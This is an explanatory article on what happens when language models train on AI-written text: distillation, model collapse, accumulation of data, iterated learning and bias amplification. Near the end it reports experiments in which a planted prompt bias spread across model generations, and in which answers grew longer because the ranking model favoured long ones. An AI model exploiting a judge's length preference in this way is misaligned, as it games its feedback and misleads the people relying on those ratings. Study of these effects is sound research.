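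Style may not fully explain Qwen's improvement, though. When the two models worked together on the contest problems, they scored 11 points higher than GPT-OSS alone under the same length limit. The joint solutions in the training set may therefore have been better as well as more familiar.

A student's own text isn't always the best choice either. Qwen's score also fell, to 14.2%, when Huang and colleagues gave it the teacher's answers and trained it on its own write-ups of them. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, tested the matter more widely by training five student models on solutions from each of 11 teachers to the same 5,000 mathematics problems. The results for one student, Qwen-2.5-7B, show that the most predictable text was not the most useful:

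| Teacher | Student's average surprise at the solutions (nats per token) | Student's score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Magistral-Small | 0.55 | 47.6% |
| Nemotron-Super | 0.60 | 48.3% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.65 | 52.0% |
| Qwen-3-30B-Thinking | 0.77 | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.83 | 47.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.36 | 42.7% |

Magistral-Small was the weakest of the 11 teachers at mathematics, so errors in its solutions could explain its low ranking. But Nemotron-Super and Qwen-3-8B were almost equally good at mathematics, and the student still learned less from Nemotron's solutions, which were more predictable than Qwen's.

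Yang and colleagues argue that the most useful text contains tokens that the student model gives a low probability but still ranks near the top of its predictions. They divide the tokens' average rank by their average surprise, so a low ratio marks promising text. Across the five students, this ratio ordered the teachers almost correctly by how useful their text was, with an average rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 would be perfect. If web text drifted towards exactly what models already predict, the extra familiarity would stop helping later models learn.

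Several other results suggest that models learn best from text written by themselves or by closely related models. *Hint Tuning* (2026) reports that models learned more from their own solutions than from those of the more capable DeepSeek-R1. In *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (2026), small Qwen models learned more from summaries by a larger Qwen model than from summaries by GPT-5-mini or human experts. The larger Qwen model's summaries also had the lowest perplexity for all four sizes of student. Huang and colleagues found that their joint method beat the teacher's own text by 1 point with a Qwen teacher, 3 points with DeepSeek-R1 and about 17 points with GPT-OSS.

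The wider comparison by Yang and colleagues does not fit such a simple rule. All four of their Qwen students did best with a Qwen teacher, but so did their Llama student. It learned less from Nemotron-Super, a teacher built on Llama. GPT-OSS was among the worst teachers for every student. Some models may write solutions that are easier for any student to learn from.

Ren and colleagues found that training on a stronger model's text improved small models, while Huang and colleagues found that it did harm. The most likely reason is that they trained different kinds of models. Huang and colleagues' model, Qwen3-8B, had already had extensive training in reasoning and had a settled way of writing, which the new text disrupted. When they used the version of Qwen from before that training, GPT-OSS's solutions improved it. Most AI-written text on the web reaches a model during pretraining, the long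 first stage in which the model learns to predict text. A model at that stage has little settled style to disrupt, so the benefits and harms found in fine-tuning may not apply.

### Does the advantage carry over to human text?

Fine-tuning on model-written answers can help a model keep skills it already has. Before any fine-tuning, Mistral solved 41% of the GSM8K problems. After Ren and colleagues trained it on human-written explanations for commonsense questions, it solved 26%. When they trained it on GPT-4's explanations for the same questions instead, it solved 46%. But GSM8K scores depend only on the final answer, so they don't measure how well Mistral predicts human-written text.

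The small models trained by Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick did badly on kinds of text they had not learned from. Those trained on the adult stories were much less coherent when continuing web pages, or even the children's stories. Training on a mixture might have helped, but Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick did not try it. The source of the training text also affects how varied a model's own writing is. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025), Llama models trained on the output of a single model wrote text with a narrow range of perplexities. Training on the output of several models generally gave higher perplexities and a wider range, and training on human text gave the highest perplexities.

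The four-word example shows how a model can learn AI-written text almost perfectly and still be worse at predicting human text. Suppose a new model trains only on text from the program that drops "that", and learns to give "that" a probability of 0.001. Its loss on the program's text is 1.02 nats, almost the lowest possible. On human text, where "that" appears 8% of the time, its loss is 1.49 nats, compared with 1.21 for the original model.

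Developers can undo some of these distortions if they know how a program sampled the text. *Ambient LLMs* (2026) had a model write at such high temperatures that the result looked like gibberish, then trained a new model on it with a method that corrects for the temperature. The new model wrote clean English, although it had never seen a proper English sentence, and it predicted ordinary text fairly well. But web pages don't record the temperature used to write them. And no such correction can bring back a word that the program cut off completely, because the text contains no sign that people ever use it there.

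## Do models get worse when they are trained on AI-written text?

When each model is trained only on text from the previous one, a rare word can disappear by chance, even if no program removes it. Each training corpus is a finite sample, and if the word isn't in it, the next model can't learn it. Model collapse begins with this loss of rare text, and quality declines later if the cycle continues long enough.

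Researchers have produced model collapse many times by training each model only on the previous model's output, but developers usually keep old corpora and continue to collect human text. In most theoretical and experimental studies of those conditions, the harm stays limited, although a small permanent loss is hard to rule out.

### How rare words disappear

Suppose a word makes up a fraction *p* of everything a model writes, and the next corpus consists of *M* tokens drawn independently from that model. Each token is some other word with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance that the whole corpus misses the word is

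(1 − *p*)^*M*.

If a word makes up one token in 100,000, a corpus of 100,000 tokens has a 37% chance of not containing it. For a corpus of a million tokens, the chance is less than one in 20,000.

Losses build up over the generations because a word that disappears can't come back. A word may also survive with only one or two occurrences, and the next model then writes it at that new, accidental frequency. If every generation has 100,000 tokens, the chance that the word has disappeared is 53% after two generations and 84% after ten. Common words are much safer. The chance that two randomly chosen tokens are different words, which is one measure of variety, would take about 69,000 generations to halve in this chain.

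Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that, in the very long run, such a chain repeats a single word forever. The chance that a given word is the one left equals its share of the original text. They also prove a similar result for a chain of bell curves, where each generation estimates the average and spread from a fixed number of samples of the previous curve. The spread shrinks to zero, and the expected distance from the original data grows without limit.

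Errors also have causes other than chance. A model may be too simple for its data, as a single bell curve is for data with two peaks, and the training procedure may introduce mistakes. More data eliminates sampling error but not these other kinds.

The 37% chance of loss applies only to something that occurs about once in the entire corpus, and real corpora are very large. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. Many facts about obscure people and places are rare enough to appear only once at that scale, but ordinary vocabulary and grammar are too common to be lost through sampling alone.

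### A chain with little or no human text

The best-known experiment on language models is also by Shumailov and colleagues. They started with OPT-125m, a small pretrained model from Meta, and fine-tuned it on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. This produced an artificial collection as large as the original. They trained the next model on it and repeated the process.

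In one version, the later models saw none of the original articles. In another, each new training set included a random 10% of the original text. The researchers ran each version five times and measured every model's perplexity on real Wikipedia text.

The model's perplexity was 115 before fine-tuning and averaged 34 after training on the real articles. In the chain with no human text, the paper describes the loss of performance as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean that perplexity rose from 20 to 28 or that it rose by 20 to 28 points. On either reading, the later models still predicted Wikipedia much better than the original model had before fine-tuning. The chain that kept 10% of the human text degraded only slightly, but it also trained for twice as many passes over the data, so the difference between the chains may not be due to the human text alone.

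The models' sample outputs look worse than their average scores. Given a passage about medieval English church towers, the first model continued with a muddled account of church architecture. After five generations, the model produced a list of languages, and after nine it wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

The researchers also used the first model to score how predictable the later models' output was. More and more of it was highly predictable, but some passages were so strange that the first model would almost never have written them. In this chain, models became worse as their text became more predictable. A new tail of errors appeared as the original tail disappeared, so a check that looked only for rare wording could have mistaken those errors for variety.

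Shumailov and colleagues generated text with beam search, which probably made the damage worse. This method looks for a likely passage by keeping the five most probable partial continuations at each step, whereas ordinary sampling draws a passage at random. Beam search therefore removes unlikely wording in every generation, in addition to anything lost by chance. The researchers penalised repetition to check whether repetitive output was to blame, but this made the models even worse and roughly doubled their perplexity.

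### What changes when developers keep the old text

Developers rarely throw away an old corpus when they collect a new one. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared replacing the old data with keeping it. They trained small models from scratch on TinyStories, had each model write a new collection of the same size, and trained the next model either on the new stories alone or on all the stories so far, including the originals.

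For a version of GPT-2 with 9 million parameters, the loss on the original kind of story started at 1.82 nats. When new stories replaced old ones, it rose to 2.39 by the fourth model and 2.91 by the tenth. When the stories accumulated, the fourth model's loss was 1.74, slightly lower than at the start. Larger models, up to 126 million parameters, followed the same pattern.

Temperature made a large difference. At a temperature of 0.3, which strongly favours likely words, replacing the stories raised the loss to 5.82 by the fourth model and 9.85 by the tenth. With accumulation, the fourth model's loss was only 1.75.

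Accumulation also gives later models more text to train on, which could explain the difference by itself. To check this, the researchers ran a third version of the experiment, in which each model trained only on text written by the model before it, but the amount of text grew each time. The loss still rose, though more slowly, so the extra text does not fully explain the difference.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple theory in which each model is a straight-line fit to noisy data. If new data replace old, every generation adds a fresh error of the same size, so the error after *n* generations is *n* times the first model's error. If data accumulate, the output from generation *i* makes up only 1/*i* of the pool, and its contribution to the squared error shrinks to 1/*i*². The total is then

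1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²,

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the first model's error.

| Text used for each new model | GPT-2's loss at the fourth model (1.82 at the start) | Error in theory at the 10th model (1 at the start) | Error in theory at the 100th model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The latest model's output, same amount each time | 2.39 | 10 | 100 |
| The latest model's output, more each time | 2.18 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
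| All text so far, including the original | 1.74 | 1.55 | 1.63 |

Models can get worse even when there is a limit on the error. In the straight-line theory, the error can end up 64% higher than with the original data alone. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) makes the same point about accumulation in general, citing earlier work which found that the final model did worse than one trained only on real data. The small improvement in the story experiment may just come from extra training, since the fourth model had four times as much text to learn from.

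The experiment also provides little evidence about what happens to the rare features of human writing, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "original" TinyStories. A test on photographs of celebrities' faces is more relevant. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues replaced the photographs with generated ones in every round, an image model ended up producing essentially a single face. When they kept the photographs and added generated ones each round, the model continued to produce varied faces, but glasses and accessories no longer seemed to appear in the new images. The model could still reproduce glasses when given a photograph that contained them, but a later model trained only on its output would have had few examples of glasses to learn from.

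### How much human text is enough?

The pool in these experiments received no new human data after the start. On the web, people go on writing, and Hardt's result about retraining with a fixed fresh share comes from a short calculation. Let *L* be the synthetic fraction of the corpus. With unlimited data and a perfect learner, the next model's probabilities match the corpus exactly:

new model = (1 − *L*) × human text + *L* × old model.

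Subtracting the human probabilities from both sides gives

new gap = *L* × old gap,

so after *t* rounds the remaining gap is *L*^*t* of the original. With 90% synthetic text, 0.9^20 is 0.12, so 12% of the gap remains after 20 rounds.

The model still converges on human text if the fresh share falls from a half to a third, a quarter, a fifth and so on, because those fractions add up to infinity. If the share falls faster, from a quarter to a ninth, a sixteenth and so on, the fractions have a finite sum and half of the original gap never closes.

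Keeping all earlier output slows everything down. Suppose that developers add *r* units of human text and *g* units of generated text to a growing pool in each round. New human text then makes up a smaller and smaller fraction of the pool, and the gap shrinks roughly as

*t*^(−*r*/(*r* + *g*)).

If 10% of each addition is human-written and the pool starts out as large as one round's addition, about 77% of the gap remains after 20 rounds, compared with 12% when developers keep only the latest output. The growing pool would take about two billion rounds to get down to 12%.

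This seems to contradict Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who found that keeping old text protects models, but the two results involve different starting data and different sources of error. Gerstgrasser's pool began with good data, and keeping it prevented new sampling errors from dominating. Hardt's theory has no sampling errors, so the only problem is a starting pool that differs from human text. Keeping everything preserves that starting pool, whether good or bad. A developer with a large archive from before 2022 therefore has reason to keep it, while one whose first corpus was already full of machine-written text would do better to replace that old output.

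The theory leaves out several things that happen in practice. It assumes unlimited data, so a model trained only on its own output would stay exactly as it was, without drift. It also assumes that programs draw text from the model's true probabilities. In the textbook example, people continue "So long and thanks for" with "that" 8% of the time. If 90% of every corpus is AI-written and programs always exclude "that", the word makes up only 0.8% of the continuations in the corpus, and every later model will give it a probability of about 0.8%. The 10% written by people keeps the word from disappearing but can't restore its original frequency. A bias in how models learn could have a similar lasting effect.

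Human writing may change too. If it shifts steadily in one direction, a model trained on 10% fresh human text each round will trail about nine rounds behind. If people start to write more like models, the gap will close because human writing has moved toward the models' writing. The formula would show the same convergence, even though the variety people used to supply would be gone.

### When more data stops helping

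A much more pessimistic result comes from Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*. They argue that even 1% of synthetic data can cause collapse, in the sense that larger and larger training sets stop improving the model. Their basic theory concerns a straight-line fit with *d* adjustable numbers and *n* training examples. A fraction *p* of the examples is synthetic and follows a slightly wrong rule. When *n* is much larger than *d*, the error on real data is approximately

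σ²*d*/*n* + *p*²*c*²,

where σ² is the amount of noise in the examples and *c*² measures how far the wrong rule is from the right one. More data shrinks the first term but leaves the second untouched.

The harm depends on the share of synthetic data. At 1%, the second term is a ten-thousandth of *c*², so if σ² and *c*² are equal, the amount of data matters more than the contamination until there are 10,000 examples for every adjustable number. At 10% the floor is a hundred times higher, and at 50% it is a quarter of *c*². The result proves that even a small contamination eventually sets a floor, but that floor can be so low that other problems matter far more.

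Giving synthetic examples less weight doesn't remove the limit in this theory. Dohmatob and colleagues show that any fixed weight above zero leaves some error, and that with enough real data the best choice is to ignore the synthetic examples. This assumes developers can tell which examples are synthetic, which is difficult for web text.

They also trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on mixtures of children's stories and synthetic imitations. The imitations were coherent, but moderate amounts of them slowed the improvement that normally comes with more training text. Based on the theory, the researchers expect improvement to plateau eventually. In a separate test using only synthetic stories, deeper models did better than shallower ones below about 10 billion training tokens and worse above 30 billion. This suggests that making models larger may not solve the problem, though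 the largest model tested had only 204 million parameters.

The basic theory assumes that the synthetic source is wrong in the same way however much data developers collect. In Hardt's theory, the model that writes the text keeps learning from people, so its errors shrink. The web probably has both kinds of error. One generation of chatbots may make a mistake that the next doesn't, but developers who keep using low sampling temperatures and cut-offs will keep removing the same kinds of wording.

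### Different meanings of collapse

Part of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "collapse". Gerstgrasser and colleagues use it for errors that keep growing, and in their theory for errors that grow without limit. They found other papers using it for output that shrinks to one or a few kinds, becomes uniform, or amplifies flaws from earlier models. Dohmatob and colleagues use it to mean that more data no longer helps. Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) counted eight definitions in *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, and *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) notes that the field still has no general definition.

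Whether an experiment shows collapse can depend on the definition. If collapse means shrinking to a single kind of output, the image model trained on accumulated faces avoided it, because its faces stayed varied. If it means losing the tail, the model showed an early form of collapse, since glasses had become rare or absent. If it means ever-growing error, the result is unclear, because the model's error kept rising, though much more slowly than when generated faces replaced the photographs. A model trained on data that is 1% synthetic may also have collapsed by Dohmatob and colleagues' standard while making almost no more mistakes than before. Even if a model's average error stays within bounds, it can still lose rare facts or styles that some people depend on.

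### Two guarantees from 2026

Most of the theory relies on very simple models, such as straight lines and bell curves. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (Wang, Niu and Li, 2026) allows almost any distribution of real data and any model flexible enough to approximate it. Under these far weaker assumptions, repeated training on a mixture of real and generated data still converges on the real distribution.

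The speed of convergence is the smaller of the model's rate of learning from clean data and the fraction of real data in each round, so human text limits the speed when it is scarce. If the fraction acts as an exponent, as it does in Hardt's growing pool, a 10% share of fresh human text would guarantee only very slow progress. The result rules out runaway failure under its assumptions, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will get close to human text within a useful number of rounds.

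Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026), in *Language Generation with Replay*, ask whether a learner can keep producing valid new sentences when its own past output comes back as training data. In their game, an opponent secretly picks a language (an infinite set of valid sentences) from a known collection and reveals examples one at a time. The learner wins if, from some point on, everything it writes is valid and new. In the replay version, the opponent may also show the learner its own earlier output, including mistakes.

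If the learner defends itself by ignoring every sentence it has written before, it can lose real evidence about the language, because the opponent can hold back a genuine example until the learner happens to write it. And if the learner writes freely from the start, the opponent can fill the stream with replayed sentences that teach it nothing. Racca and colleagues avoid these problems in some cases by restricting what the learner writes until it has seen enough genuine examples.

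Whether replay does harm depends on what the learner has to achieve:

- If one fixed number of examples is enough for every language in the collection, replay makes no difference, and the learner needs no extra examples.
- If the number may vary from language to language, there are collections that a learner can master normally but not with replay. This can happen even when the languages can be numbered one by one.
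- If the learner only has to succeed eventually, with no limit set in advance, replay does no harm for any collection that can be numbered in this way, but it can for larger ones.
- If the learner must settle on a whole language and not just write individual sentences, replay can defeat it even when the collection is finite.

The last case most resembles releasing a model that anyone can use to write anything, because the opponent may reuse any sentence the model could produce. But a learner could win the game just by writing endless new sentences of one narrow type, so even the favourable results don't guarantee that a model will keep producing rare kinds of text.

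### Does the harm come from the text or from the loop?

*Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* reports an October 2026 experiment in which a closed loop, where a model learned from its own latest output, did far more damage than learning from a frozen writer. The baseline was a model that wrote and read its own text but didn't learn from it.

After about 128,000 tokens, the closed loop had raised loss on human-written book passages by 3.01 nats for a model labelled 125M and by 6.00 nats for one labelled 760M. An extra 3 nats multiplies perplexity by about 20. Freezing the writer, which breaks the feedback, cut these increases by more than 98%, to 0.05 and 0.07 nats, even though the learner still trained on synthetic text. The closed loop also raised a 3B model's loss by 0.40 nats, but the researchers tried the frozen writer only on the two smaller models.

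Bad text from the loop could harm other models. When the researchers fed a recording of it to a different 125M model, having it in the context raised the loss on real text by 1.6 nats, and learning from it added another 2.3. The frozen writer did little harm because its text never deteriorated in this way.

Regular doses of human text nearly stopped the loop. The researchers replaced some of the 105 generated passages with real ones, spaced evenly:

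| Real passages out of 105 | Share of the damage that remained |
|---|---|
| 5 | 87% |
| 11 | 37% |
| 21 | 7% |
| 33 | 6% |

Grouping the 33 real passages into bursts left about 60% of the damage. The total amount of human text mattered less than how long the model went without any. If the same holds for successive generations of models, a steady supply of new human writing would protect them better than an occasional large purchase of books. That is a big extrapolation, since this model updated every 1,024 tokens and learned from a single stream, while developers train new models months apart on text from many sources.

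The damage was also very uneven. In a separate test late in the stream, learning from a recorded passage added 0.75 nats on average, but the median increase was close to zero. All of the increases above 0.5 nats came from 4 of the 24 recorded streams. An average over a few chains of models could easily miss such failures or exaggerate how common they are.

### Models that learn from each other

On the web, models from many companies learn from each other's text, not just from their own text or that of one unchanging model. In *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026) fine-tuned one model on science questions and another on school mathematics, and trained both on extracts from books. For up to 15 generations, both models trained on a mixture of their original human data and new text the two had written.

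One experiment used two copies of OPT-350m, one trained on science and the other on mathematics. When the science model trained only on its own human data, its loss on mathematics rose from 3.1 to 3.5. When half of the training data came from the two models, that loss fell to 1.8, and neither model got worse at its own subject. The science model had in effect learned some mathematics from the other model's text. When the models trained on no human data after the start, the science model's loss on mathematics still fell, to 2.2, but the mathematics model's rose from 1.8 to 2.2.

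Sharing also made the models more alike. Vu and colleagues measured how similar in meaning two Llama models' answers were, on a scale where 1 is the highest score. On the science questions, similarity rose from 0.73 to 0.88 when half of the data was synthetic, and fell slightly, to 0.70, when none was. A model can gain knowledge from another model's text while the pair loses variety, and comparing accuracy alone would show only the gain. The experiment added no new human text after the start. Adding some might have kept the two models less alike.

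Theory suggests that the effect of synthetic text on a model depends on where the text originally came from. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) treats models as points in a network, with links showing which models learn from which others. Whether a model collapses depends on whether some path leads to it from an unstable source, even one several steps away. A model trained only on synthetic text can avoid collapse if all of that text traces back to stable sources. Developers can rarely trace web text back to its original source.

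*Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) adds that circular paths are especially risky, because an error can grow with each trip around the loop. The paper's conditions for stability are easier to meet when synthetic text has less weight in training. It also finds that models with different human data become more alike when they learn from each other. The experiments used artificial clusters of points and small images, so the strength of these effects in language models is unknown.

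### Evidence from real crawls

In 2024, Hugging Face, the company that built FineWeb, published the closest thing to a direct test on web data. Its researchers trained models of 1.8 billion parameters, each on a single Common Crawl snapshot, and tested them all on the same benchmarks. Models trained on the last few snapshots scored well, even though phrases typical of ChatGPT had become much more common in those snapshots. The researchers concluded that synthetic text didn't seem to be doing drastic harm, but they could not tell whether it was helping.

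Snapshots differ in many other ways, including which sites the crawler visited, so gains from something else could have hidden a loss from AI text. Benchmark averages also measure the tail poorly, and there was much less AI text at the time. The growth rates that Visokay and colleagues estimated imply that about 8% of pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in spring 2024, a third of the share in August 2026.

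New models have become far more capable while the AI-written share of the web has grown. Training on that text may still have done some harm, but any harm must have been smaller than the gains from better methods, more computing power and better data.

The fresh share in current corpora is probably high enough to prevent the extreme failures seen in closed chains. In the earlier example where filters favoured AI text, the fresh share was 77%. Under Hardt's assumptions, training on such a corpus would close about 99% of the gap in three rounds. If models never used a particular expression, it would still appear in the corpus at 77% of its human frequency. That loss would barely affect an average score, but it would grow if the fresh share kept falling or if people also stopped using the expression.

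## Does repeated learning pull text towards what the learner already expects?

When words disappear from a chain of models by chance, equally rare words are equally at risk. An inductive bias, such as a mild preference for "strived" over "strove", instead pushes each generation in the same direction.

Cognitive scientists use iterated learning, in which each learner learns from the previous learner's output, to explain why human languages have the features they do. Under the simplest assumptions, the starting data eventually stops mattering, and the output reflects what the learners already expected. Experiments on language models have found a similar pull, but they also suggest that filtering can redirect it and human text can weaken it.

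### A chain of rational learners

The standard theory uses Bayes' rule to describe how a learner updates its beliefs. Before hearing anything, the learner gives every possible language a probability, called its prior. After hearing some speech, it multiplies each prior by the probability that a speaker of that language would have said those words, then rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives the posterior probabilities. The prior represents the learner's inductive bias, since the higher a language's prior, the less evidence the learner needs to favor it.

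In a simple example, two languages, A and B, have different words for the same thing. Every learner gives A a prior probability of 0.6 and B a prior probability of 0.4. Speakers use their own language's word 80% of the time and the other word 20% of the time. Each learner hears one word from the previous learner, picks a language at random according to the posterior, and says one word to the next learner.

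A learner who hears A's word gives A a probability of

(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.86.

After hearing B's word, the probability of A is

(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.27.

A learner picks A with probability 0.86 after hearing A's word and 0.27 after hearing B's. A speaker of A says A's word 80% of the time, so the next learner picks A with probability 0.8 × 0.86 + 0.2 × 0.27, or 0.74. After a speaker of B, that probability is 0.2 × 0.86 + 0.8 × 0.27, or 0.39. If the chain starts with B, the probability of A is 0.39 in the next generation, then 0.53, 0.57 and 0.59. It levels off at 0.6, because 0.6 × 0.74 + 0.4 × 0.39 is also 0.6. In the long run, 60% of the generations speak A, a share equal to its prior probability.

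*Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) proves that such chains settle on the prior whatever the languages are like and however much data each learner gets. Only the first learner learns directly from the starting language, while the prior influences every learner. The proof requires that a chain can move between languages. If speakers never made mistakes and A and B had no words in common, whichever language came first would last forever.

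B can come back after it disappears, unlike a rare word lost by chance. A learner who has heard only A's word may still pick B, so the chain is at B 40% of the time. Whether variety survives depends on how much of it the learners expect.

*Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (Chazelle and Wang, 2016) describes experiments that reveal expectations people had not been taught. In 1932 the psychologist Frederic Bartlett had one person draw an owl from memory, then showed the drawing to the next person to redraw, and so on. After about 20 people, the owl had turned into a cat. In a later experiment, the first person saw points scattered around a falling line and tried to reproduce them. Nine people later, the points followed a rising line.

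### How much data it takes to resist the prior

Giving each learner more data slows the drift but doesn't change where it ends. If each learner in the two-language example heard ten words instead of one, someone learning from a speaker of B would end up speaking A only 3% of the time. The influence of the starting language would take about 13 generations to halve.

A chain can keep its original language if each learner gets slightly more data than the one before. Chazelle and Wang proved that the amount only has to grow with the logarithm of the generation number. By their formula, a chain that starts with B has at least a 90% chance of still being in B at any later point if the first learner hears 44 words, the hundredth 95 and the thousandth 121.

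Rare features need much more data. If the two languages differ only in their word for something that comes up once in a million utterances, the first learner would need about 39 million utterances by the same formula. That is still tiny compared with the trillions of tokens used to train a large model, so for an ideal learner with a corpus of that size, the prior would matter only for extremely rare words and facts.

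Language models are not ideal learners, so this calculation is probably too optimistic. They have limited capacity, they may train on a rare fact without retaining it, and developers often run them at a low temperature, which makes likely words even more likely. A model can therefore shift even common features of language that were accurately represented in its training data.

### When learners pick the likeliest language

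Learners may choose the language with the highest posterior. In the example, a learner who hears A's word then always picks A, and one who hears B's word always picks B. The chain spends half its time in each language, so the preference for A has no effect. Griffiths and Kalish showed that this holds for any prior for A between 0.5 and 0.8. Above 0.8, learners pick A whatever they hear, and B disappears permanently.

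When the two languages partly overlap, a weak preference for one can have a large effect. Suppose half of all utterances are about things that both languages have the same word for. These utterances give no evidence for either language, so the learner relies on its prior and picks A. By Griffiths and Kalish's formula, the chain then spends 86% of its time in A, even if the prior for A is only 0.51. If learners instead picked a language at random in proportion to its posterior probability, the chain would spend 51% of its time in A.

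Language models resemble both kinds of learner. Training searches for a single set of weights that fits the data well, which is closer to picking the likeliest answer. But a model's next-token probabilities can reflect uncertainty between several possibilities, and a program that samples from those probabilities without sharpening them behaves more like a learner that samples its answer. Lowering the temperature moves the program back towards picking the likeliest answer. A writing tool's settings could therefore affect how strongly a chain of learners exaggerates a small preference.

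A language model's prior also depends on the stage of training. Griffiths and Kalish define a prior broadly, as everything that affects how easily a learner adopts a hypothesis, including what it has learned from other data. For a model trained from scratch, the prior comes from its design and training method. For a fine-tuned model, it also includes what the model learned in pretraining, mostly from human text. A chain of fine-tuned models could therefore drift towards typical human writing in some respects, though without its less common features.

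### Compression and communication

A language with one word for everything would be the easiest to learn, but it would be useless for communication. *Linguistic structure is an evolutionary trade-off between simplicity and expressivity* (Smith, Tamariz and Kirby, 2013) describes a 2008 experiment in which people learned made-up words for moving coloured shapes. Each person's answers were used to teach the next person. The words were random at first, but later participants learned them more accurately because the language had lost distinctions between objects. In the most extreme case, all but one of the objects ended up with the same name.

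In a second version, the researchers removed any word that stood for more than one object before passing the language on. The language again became easier to learn, but it kept its distinctions because its words developed separate parts for colour, shape and movement. Linguists call such a language compositional, because the meaning of a word comes from the meanings of its parts. A person who knows the parts can also name a combination of colour, shape and movement they have never seen.

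Smith and colleagues then built a simulation to separate the two pressures. It had four meanings, four possible words and 256 possible languages, and its learners preferred simple ones. The outcome depended on who was learning and how they spoke:

- When new learners joined in every generation and speakers ignored ambiguity, languages with one word for everything took over. They became even more common than the learners' prior would predict.
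- When the same two speakers kept talking to each other and avoided ambiguous words, they kept the unsystematic language they started with.
- When new learners joined and speakers avoided ambiguity, compositional languages won.

Kirby and colleagues reached the same conclusion with simulations and laboratory experiments in *Compression and communication in the cultural evolution of linguistic structure* (2015). Learning favours languages with short descriptions, while communication favours languages that can express many things.

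These pressures may also explain features that human languages share. Apparently no language has a simple word for a quantity, like "all", "some" or "few", that means anything like "an even number of". *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, 2026) describes ease of learning and efficient communication as two prominent explanations for such patterns.

It can therefore be good or bad when AI-written text becomes easier to learn. A set of instructions may become easier to learn because writers adopt consistent terms, or because they leave out exceptions. Both changes would lower a model's loss, but only the second would make the instructions less useful. When readers or tests reject web text that fails to convey what it should, this selection has some of the same effect as the need to communicate.

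### Small preferences in large models

*Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) applies this theory to language models. It divides each generation into three phases: the learner studies its predecessor's output, uses a task to test what it has learned, and writes examples for the next learner. The paper predicts that the chain will settle on the hypothesis with the highest prior among those that pass the test.

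This prediction is stronger than Griffiths and Kalish's findings for learners that pick the likeliest answer. In the two-language example with no overlap, a chain of these learners never settles, because a single misleading word is enough to make a learner switch languages. The prediction is more plausible when each learner gets plenty of examples, but even then it describes only a tendency.

In one set of experiments, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral worked on a puzzle about which objects switch on a light. Each generation saw some examples, guessed the rule and wrote new examples for the next. The models learned only from the examples in their prompts, and their weights stayed fixed. To plant a bias, the researchers renamed one object "screen" and told the model to turn off the screen after the experiment, an instruction unrelated to the puzzle. Over the generations, the models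 became more confident that the screen's status in the rule was "off". When the examples provided little evidence about the rule, the models became nearly certain of this with five of the six versions of the prompt.

Testing each guess kept the models more accurate. Without testing, the final rules from an older version of GPT-3.5 explained an average of 4.8 of the eight original examples. This rose to 7.0 when the model checked its own guesses and to 7.7 when an outside program checked them. But the outside check didn't remove the planted bias. The final rule had the screen off in 80% of these chains, compared with 70% without testing. The researchers had chosen examples that fitted a rule with the screen off, so such a rule could pass the check. Filtering for correctness can therefore leave a bias in place when several answers are equally correct.

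Another experiment had models invent acronyms, some of which spelled common words. In each generation, the model saw the previous 20 examples and wrote 20 more. When 4 of the first 20 were common words, 94% were common by the end. When only 2 were, the result varied widely between runs and averaged 44%. When the researchers passed on only uncommon acronyms, the final share of common words stayed between 22% and 50%, depending on the starting mix.

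The researchers also tested a method that changes a model's weights. Llama-2-7B wrote several answers to each question, another model ranked them by helpfulness, and training then favoured the best answer over the worst. The answers grew longer with each round. When the researchers told the ranking model to prefer concise answers, the growth slowed and the answers stayed helpful, but demanding very short answers made them less helpful.

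The growth in length may have come from the ranking model's bias rather than Llama's prior. Language models that judge answers tend to rate long ones higher, so even a model with no initial bias towards length would learn to write longer answers. On the web, biases in how text is selected can also build up in the same way as biases in how it is written.

### Ten generations of two language models

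In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) report the most detailed test on ordinary prose. They fine-tuned a model on 50,000 passages from the Pile, a public collection of training text. The model then wrote 50,000 new passages, which they used to train the next generation. They did this for ten generations with Llama-2-7B and again with Mistral-7B, and ran every version five times.

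The three chains differed in which passages they passed on: one kept everything, one kept a random 70%, and one kept the best 70%. To find the best passages, a larger Llama model checked whether a reader could answer questions from each passage, whether its statements were consistent with each other, and whether its meaning survived summarizing. This quality filter stood in for communication. The random filter was a control that removed the same amount of text regardless of content.

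Guo and colleagues measured compositionality by comparing pairs of sentences. The score is high when sentences with similar meanings also have similar grammatical structures, as in "Anna sent a letter to her brother" and "The shop sent a parcel to the customer". The score started at 0.41 for Llama, close to the 0.43 for human writing. With no filter, it rose to 0.47 by the third generation and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth.

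| Measure (Llama) | Start | Generation 10, no filter | Random filter | Quality filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositionality | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
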